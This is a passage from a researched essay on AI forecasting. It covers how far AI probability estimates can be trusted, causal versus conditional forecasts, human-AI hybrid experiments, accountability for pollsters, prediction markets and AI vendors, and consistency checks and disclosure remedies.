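Waiting for the result would not help much either. If Alexander thought the chance of a treaty was 10% and an AI said 2%, seeing no treaty would raise a neutral observer's confidence that the AI's estimate was the better one only from 50% to 52%. It would take about twenty similar, unrelated questions, all ending in "no", to raise that confidence to 85%.

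Forecasters' poor record on AI also counts in Alexander's favour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for the following years. AI experts did better than superforecasters but also underestimated progress. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and AI matched it that July.

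These mistakes, though, were about what AI systems would be able to do, while a treaty depends on what two governments are willing to sign. Faster progress might frighten them into an agreement or make each more determined to win. Insiders also have no general advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

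Alexander admits it is "a bad look" to reject an AI forecast the first time one seriously challenges his views. Anyone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast as outside the system's range, so it would be fairer to decide whether to trust a system on a question before seeing its answer. His argument also gives no reason to think the true figure is higher. A forecaster with no relevant record could be wrong in either direction, although a 1% forecast can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

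On such questions, a panel may be more useful for working out how an event could come about than for estimating its probability. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that policymakers need to explore a range of possible futures, including unexpected and desirable ones, because a single prediction can make the future seem fixed. For the treaty, diplomats and chip engineers could list what each government would have to accept and which early signs to watch for. The paper does not test whether exploring a range of futures leads to better decisions.

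### The effect of a decision

Even if the treaty's chance were correctly forecast at 1%, a campaigner deciding whether to give up would still need to know how much campaigning raises that chance and how much the treaty would be worth. Most advice likewise depends on what an outcome is worth and on a forecast of how much an action would change its chance.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some other event happens. A causal forecast estimates how much the event would change that chance. In Alexander's example, a party is choosing between a moderate and a socialist candidate for president. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a recession, and that voters in a recession are more likely to support both the party and its socialist candidate.

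| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the party nominates the socialist | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the socialist would win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the moderate would win | 90% | 50% |

If the party nominates the socialist, there is a 90% chance that the economy is in recession, so the party's chance of winning is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If it nominates the moderate, the chance of a recession is 10%, and its chance of winning is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. The conditional forecast is 22 points higher for the socialist, but the moderate would do 10 points better in either economy, so a party that chose its candidate by these forecasts would reduce its chance of winning.

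The remedy is to forecast the recession and no-recession cases separately, then weight each case by its probability, which is the same whoever the party nominates. That gives 70% for the moderate and 60% for the socialist. A real decision has many background conditions. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Asking people to forecast them all would be absurd, but using an AI would only cost more. At $8 a forecast, it would cost about $8,200 for each candidate.

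Someone still has to choose the ten conditions. Leaving out the recession brings back the original mistake. Including something that the choice of candidate affects, such as fundraising, hides part of that choice's effect. Subject experts should know what causes what, but there is little evidence about how good they are at judging this either.

Prediction markets cannot settle causal questions. If a party nominates one candidate, for example, nobody sees how the other would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand the concept. To test causal forecasts, its researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the decision's true effect and compare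 it with the forecast. FutureSearch has already added causal forecasts to its product, but there is no published evidence of how accurate they are.

### People forecasting with AI

Combining people and AI might beat either alone, but experiments have given mixed results. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest early trial. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online made forecasts about five weeks ahead for six quantities, such as a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and the control group had a much weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

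The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo cut people's errors by 24% to 28%. The deliberately biased assistant did as well as the good one, but mainly because of one question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many people seem to have confused with its price. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much an assistant helps compared with having no assistant.

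It also tested whether a shared assistant makes the crowd's combined forecast less accurate, and found no consistent harm. The results without the Bitcoin question are worrying, however. The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate, as the theory of shared errors would predict. Individuals who used it had an average error of 0.47, against 0.67 for the control group (lower is better), but their median forecast had an error of 0.28, against 0.15 for the control group's. The good assistant improved both individual and crowd accuracy. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only five questions and an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

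Ming (2026) ran a smaller follow-up with newer models, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming asked 77 people in Berkeley, working in teams of three, to forecast Polymarket contracts that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and sorted those who had AI by how they had used it.

| Group | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
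|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who worked through the questions with the AI did better than the AI models and almost as well as the market. But the 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, barely better than people without it and much worse than the AI models alone. Those who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. People who scored higher on seeing other points of view made better use of the AI, but general intelligence made no clear difference.

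Ming calls the study a pilot, and it should be repeated before anyone relies on it. Two of the groups had only nine members each, and Ming sorted people after the event, so the careful ones might have done well anyway. Scores within most groups also varied surprisingly little, given that each person answered only ten questions. Polymarket's prices were public, so some of the best forecasters may have looked them up.

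Outside the laboratory, Spiro looked for signs that AI was making human forecasts more alike. The study compared the crowd's forecasts with those of later language models on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd did move towards the models' answers, but mostly because its later forecasts and the models' were both closer to the truth. After adjusting for that, the crowd moved about 0.2 points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, which was not distinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones after January 2023, when few people were used to asking a chatbot.

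In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment says the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. The company uses AI to draft questions and reports, but always keeps people involved in client work. It expects machines to do well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, thinks people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". But people also reason from the past, and the superforecasters who underestimated AI were forecasting under those conditions. The company says AI has not equalled its panels in client work, but admits that the sample is small.

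*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a rule for combining human and AI judgment with fewer people than a panel. A person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. Suppose each of the three is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, so the final answer is right 64% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 90%, of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be equally accurate, but the rule needs only 1.32 people per question on average. If the first person and the AI always made the same mistakes, the rule would be right only 80% of the time.

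The benefit of adding people may also be temporary. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where they say a human partner made a real difference to a computer for only about ten years, until 2004. After that, the machines were much stronger.

### Where new experts would come from

People become good forecasters by making many forecasts and seeing the results. According to Hatch, a person must answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment's public site before the company will consider them as a superforecaster. A minimum of that size makes sense statistically. Suppose a beginner gives a 90% chance to events that happen 75% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, about 15 events will have happened instead of the expected 18, which could be bad luck. After 100, about 75 will have happened instead of 90, which is almost certainly not bad luck.

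If customers send their short questions to machines, beginners may have fewer chances to practise, and there may later be fewer experts to judge the hard questions. There is good evidence that practice and training improve forecasting, including the Good Judgment Project's training experiment, but none yet that AI is reducing practice. Forecasting sites are still open to people, and anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup alongside the bots. The paid work that motivates people to practise might disappear first.

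No one has shown that practice on short-term questions prepares people for long-term or unprecedented ones. If a machine's record of forecasting interest rates a month ahead is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a treaty, so is a person's. Negotiators and vaccine researchers learn most of what they know on the job, so the supply of subject experts depends more on how AI changes those jobs than on forecasting practice.

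AI could also make people better forecasters. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional Go players chose better moves after the arrival of programs stronger than any human. But Go players can compare their moves with the program's immediately, whereas forecasters must wait months to learn whether they or the machine were right.

Ming tested an AI model that might suit teaching, one that asked questions and refused to give answers. About 30% of its users worked through the problems with it, compared with 21% of people using ordinary models, but only 30 people used it, so the difference could easily be chance. Those inclined to copy did no better than people without AI. Users rated the model between 1 and 2 out of 10, so few would choose it over one that simply gave them the answer.

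Forecasting may be worth doing even for people who will never match a machine. Harford compares leaving it to an AI to having a chatbot write an essay, since the user misses the thinking that goes into the drafts. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes found that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasts require an open mind. People who only look up an AI's odds would miss that benefit, which is a reason to keep running tournaments for people even if nobody needs their forecasts.

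## Who answers for a wrong probability

When their forecasts are badly wrong, pollsters can lose clients, traders can lose money, and superforecasters can lose their ranking. A company that sells AI forecasts can lose customers too, but those customers rarely keep a record of the forecasts they received, and the company may have replaced the system by the time the event happens.

### What the older sources have to lose

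Pollsters mostly regulate themselves. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a US professional body, pledge to follow an ethics code, which they amended in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires them to publish certain facts with every result, including who paid for the research, the exact question wording, how they found the respondents and how they weighted the answers. They must supply further details, such as the figures needed to calculate a response rate, within 30 days of a request. AAPOR (2026) gave the growing use of AI as one reason for the changes. A pollster who uses AI to collect or process data must now disclose what it did and how people checked its work, and may not use the word "poll" for AI-generated answers.

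The code also obliges members to correct public errors in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the error appeared. However, AAPOR does not certify anyone's competence, and a firm that never joined has not agreed to follow the code. Disclosure also works only if someone checks it. Wedgewood Polls gave trackers acceptable answers about its methods, and FiftyPlusOne caught it inventing surveys only after seeing its raw data. The code expects members to share such data on request but lets them withhold it for up to a year, when the election is usually over.

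Traders who misjudge the odds lose money. But a business that planned around a bad price has nobody to complain to, because no one person set it, and regulators pursue dishonest trading rather than inaccurate prices. Exchanges have their reputations at stake. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026) quotes a Politico report that treated the elections as a test of those reputations.

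In April 2026, the CFTC's chairman promised Congress that the agency would go after manipulation and insider trading (*Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig*, 2026). A week later, the agency brought its first insider-trading charges over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). It alleges that an army master sergeant helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used classified information to bet on it. He allegedly staked about $33,934 on Polymarket and made more than $400,000, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). If all his contracts paid out, he bought them for about 8 cents each.

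If the charges are true, his bets pushed the price towards the right answer, so misleading the public was not his offence. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on inside information in these markets is generally unlawful only if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source. Some exchanges' own rules are stricter.

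In July the CFTC settled a case against the former congressman George Santos, its first over manipulation in a prediction market. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) reports the agency's finding that Santos bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while making misleading statements to move the price. He had to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). His lawyer said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Washington Examiner's *George Santos pays $35,000 to settle suspicious Kalshi trades*). Leaving aside the ban and legal costs, having to give up the profit and pay an equal penalty deters only people who think they have at least an even chance of getting caught.

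The CFTC has also warned exchanges that contracts on whether someone will attend an event or say certain words are especially open to manipulation, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. In June, the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed changes to how it decides which contracts are against the public interest. Much of the debate is about sport, which reportedly makes up more than 85% of Kalshi's trading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

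Good Judgment chooses superforecasters by their public scores, so they have personal records to protect. Customers see less evidence of accuracy, because the company chooses and grades many of its published comparisons itself, as it did for the sixteen Senate races. When a panel forecasts something about 2040, nobody can score the forecast for years, so the main safeguard is that the panel's members are named.

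### Why an AI forecaster is harder to hold to account

AI vendors do face some discipline. Public leaderboards rank their systems, and a vendor that trades on its own forecasts loses money when they are wrong. But a vendor's track record belongs to a particular version of its system. FutureSearch forecast a 7% chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, and the system that produced the forecast will probably be out of use more than a decade before then.

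A newer version of a model may forecast less accurately than an older one. When Li and colleagues compared language models on about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. Vendors retire old versions, so Li and colleagues listed the exact identifier of each model to let others repeat the test while the models were still available.

The same version can also give different users different odds. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked an open model from OpenAI about the next day's returns on various stocks, putting each question in a separate session, as separate users would. They added irrelevant remarks to some questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the model's answers contradict one another more, in some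 cases about ten times as much. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism or offered a gut feeling of 70%. Andrews and Sarkar tested the remarks on only one model, released in August 2025, and only on stocks. But if newer systems behave similarly, a company could give dozens of different odds on a Senate race and later point to whichever looked best.

### How many questions it takes to catch a bad forecaster

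Even if a vendor stands by a single number, one outcome cannot prove that number wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. For example, an AI forecaster that gives 70% to events that happen 60% of the time is ten points too high, but no single outcome would prove it.

An auditor could count the events that happened and raise the alarm if the total fell outside the range that a calibrated forecaster would stay within 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the ten-point error, the auditor needs

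*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 172 questions.

The first square root allows for luck in a calibrated forecaster's results, and the second allows for luck in the faulty forecaster's. With 100 questions, the auditor would catch the error only about 60% of the time. To catch an error of five points, the auditor would need about 680 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but Senate races are not. If the results of sixteen races had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only 16/(1 + 15 × 0.1) = 6.4 independent questions. Reaching 172 independent questions would then take 27 elections, or more than 50 years. A slant towards one party is therefore very hard to find from Senate results alone.

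A Brier score (lower is better) is even less likely to reveal the fault, because an error of ten points adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to it. Even with about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues' scores had a margin of error of about ±0.01. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions narrows the margin, which let them detect the gap of 0.009 between the two versions of Opus.

### When the vendor has a stake

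FutureSearch and Preseen, the two companies that gave Alexander odds on respiratory infections and the AI treaty, both trade on their own forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Trading gives them a reason to be accurate, but it could also give a dishonest vendor a reason to mislead. A company could buy contracts at 50 cents, tell its customers the chance is 70%, and sell to them as the price rises. It would make money even if its own forecast had been 50%. There is no evidence that either company has done this.

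US law probably covers the worst cases. Levin and colleagues describe a CFTC rule against deliberate or reckless statements that are materially false or misleading and made in connection with such trades. Santos presumably knew whether he planned to attend the speech. To show that a vendor had lied about a probability, an investigator would need a record of the probability its system had produced.

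Questions about AI create another possible conflict of interest, because AI forecasters usually run on a leading AI company's language model. A US–China treaty to slow down AI, for example, would restrict those companies. Nothing suggests that this affected the low odds FutureSearch and Preseen gave the treaty, but a campaigner for the treaty can't check that from the numbers alone.

### Checking forecasts before they resolve

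Some questions resolve decades from now or never, but an auditor can still check whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another. Suppose an AI gives a treaty a probability of 0.6 and, when asked separately, gives 0.5 to there being no treaty. If the AI had to trade at those prices, a trader could sell it a $1 contract on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader keeps $0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make one against a forecaster if and only if the forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent.

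*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten tests based on this idea. One checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another checks that two wordings of the same question get the same answer. A harder one checks that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both.

The simple gap can be a poor measure of how bad a contradiction is. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the 0.01 is a much more serious mistake, because the first answer implies that it should be 0.11. Paleka and colleagues therefore calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated dealer like Hanson's. If the forecaster gives *p* to an event and *r* to its opposite, that profit is

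−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5 gets a contradiction score of 0.010. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 gets 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.01 as a failure. On questions taken from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this test 58% of the time.

Andrews and Sarkar measure the guaranteed profit per dollar staked instead. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 gives $0.05, and each probability would also have to move by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, to make the two consistent. Among fifteen models, the figure ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. The best model's figure rose to between 0.007 and 0.008 on questions about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can test the accuracy of those forecasts until the results are known.

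Consistency is an imperfect sign of accuracy. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the more consistent models were usually more accurate. In Paleka and colleagues' study, failures on the conditional test had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the test of opposites, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so that test, though the easiest to understand, is not a dependable guide to accuracy. Part of any correlation arises because better models tend to do better at everything.

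A forecaster can also be consistent and useless. One that answers 50% to everything passes the tests on opposites and rewordings, and one that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% passes all the consistency tests. A politically slanted forecaster can pass too. If a Democrat's true chance is 60% and the AI's forecast is 70%, the AI is still consistent as long as it gives the Republican 30%.

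Vendors can make their forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the tests it was adjusted for, but not reliably on other tests, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by looking at the reasons behind the forecasts. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and broader or narrower versions. They then trained a small language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and revise them together. On recent ForecastBench questions, this reduced contradictions by 82–90% and lowered a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the score improved by 2.7% instead of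 9.3%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions rather than from resolving contradictions.

They also found that Platt scaling, the kind of correction Bridgewater uses on forecasts that are too close to 50%, increased contradictions by 28%. In a three-way race, Bridgewater's formula would turn forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% into 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to 77%.

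### Should forecasting skill license AI opinions?

Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that forecasting could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies mostly train chatbots to avoid giving opinions on controversial questions, because customers object to any sign of partisanship. He thinks this will become a waste as people hand more of their thinking to AI, but he doesn't want AI's opinions to be those of its makers, a government or an angry public. Forecasting offers an alternative, because anyone can check which method makes the best predictions and have the AI apply it to harder questions. If a user asked how to vote, the AI would describe what the world might look like under each candidate and help the user decide which they preferred, without recommending a candidate itself.

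The weakness is that the AI would earn its licence on questions unlike the ones voters ask. Most tournament questions resolve within months, while a voter wants to know how the economy would do over four years under each of two candidates. Only one will take office, so the forecast for the loser never resolves. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

As an intermediate test, researchers could record AI forecasts for one, two and five years ahead and check whether their advantage over simple rules, such as extending a trend, shrinks at longer ranges. If it did not, trusting a ten-year forecast would be more reasonable, but the test would take five years. Alexander himself doubts that today's systems would beat the smartest people he trusts on a question like how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades.

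Even perfectly calibrated forecasts could push a voter in one direction, because someone has to choose what to forecast. One AI might report economic growth and petrol prices under each candidate, and another might report deportations and carbon emissions. Both could be accurate and leave the same voter with opposite impressions, and their Brier scores would not measure the choice of what to forecast.

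Alexander's other example is an AI that reads a couple's messages and puts their chance of divorce within five years at 85%. This forecast does resolve, and a company could score forecasts like it over thousands of couples. But many couples with bad odds might not marry, and those who did could be unusually committed. If only 60% of the couples who married divorced, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had been wrong or its warning had changed who got married.

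Alexander also thinks machines may partly escape the accusations of bias that human forecasters face. Research on public attitudes gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge language models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant. In a Pew survey published that April, 55% of US adults said they were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Neither study covered probabilities, which people might trust more than opinions. But people who already think a chatbot's answers lean to one side could reasonably suspect its odds too. They could not simply correct for a slant either, because the synthetic voters of 2026 erred towards the Republicans in one study and towards the Democrats in another.

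Alexander is pessimistic about whether people will listen. He sees well-informed people, including some who build or invest in AI systems, posting claims that a chatbot could quickly refute. He thinks trust is more likely to grow slowly, over years of visibly good predictions. For that to happen, the public would need to be able to see which predictions were good.

### Remedies and their costs

A dated public archive would help most, because every other check depends on a record. Before the events happened, a vendor would publish its forecasts on a fixed list of questions, with the date and the exact system version. The list has to be fixed in advance, or the vendor could publish only its successes. It should also leave out customers' private questions, such as whether to marry. Storage costs almost nothing, but a company that trades on its forecasts would be giving them away. It could instead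 publish a digital fingerprint of the forecast file immediately and the file itself after the questions resolve, so that anyone could confirm the company had not changed it.

Vendors could also disclose how they made a forecast, much as AAPOR's members do for a poll. They would state the model, the wording of the question, the sources the model read, any formula that adjusted the answer, and whether the company had money on the result. Begin and colleagues propose a disclosure for traders that would cover only the model. Fuller disclosure could let rivals copy a good method and help fraudsters plant fake polls on the sites a system reads. A vendor could reduce the risk of planted polls by naming its sources only after the question resolves.

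An archive would also let outsiders score a vendor against the price-copying baseline, to see whether customers are getting more than they could read on Kalshi for free. That comparison is only possible where a market exists, and it would take hundreds of resolved questions. A new company might have no meaningful score for a year or more, and investors or customers might not wait that long.

Competition between several providers would make it harder for any one of them to mislead the public. Five forecasts at $8 each would cost only $40, but readers would lose the shared number that makes public odds useful in an argument. Five providers that used the same language model would also offer much less protection than five that used different models.

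Finally, vendors could publish a range with each probability. Running the system several times and reporting the spread can be badly misleading. The model that Andrews and Sarkar tested most gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, although its answers to related questions contradicted one another. Varying the wording, the sources and the underlying model would give a better range, but might cost ten times as much as a single forecast. Ranges are also hard to score, since nobody observes an event's true chance, and a vendor could avoid criticism by always making them wide, so the vendor should still publish one main figure for the archive. If the treaty forecast had come as 1%, with other wordings and models giving up to 6%, the campaigner would have known how much the answer depended on the wording and the model.
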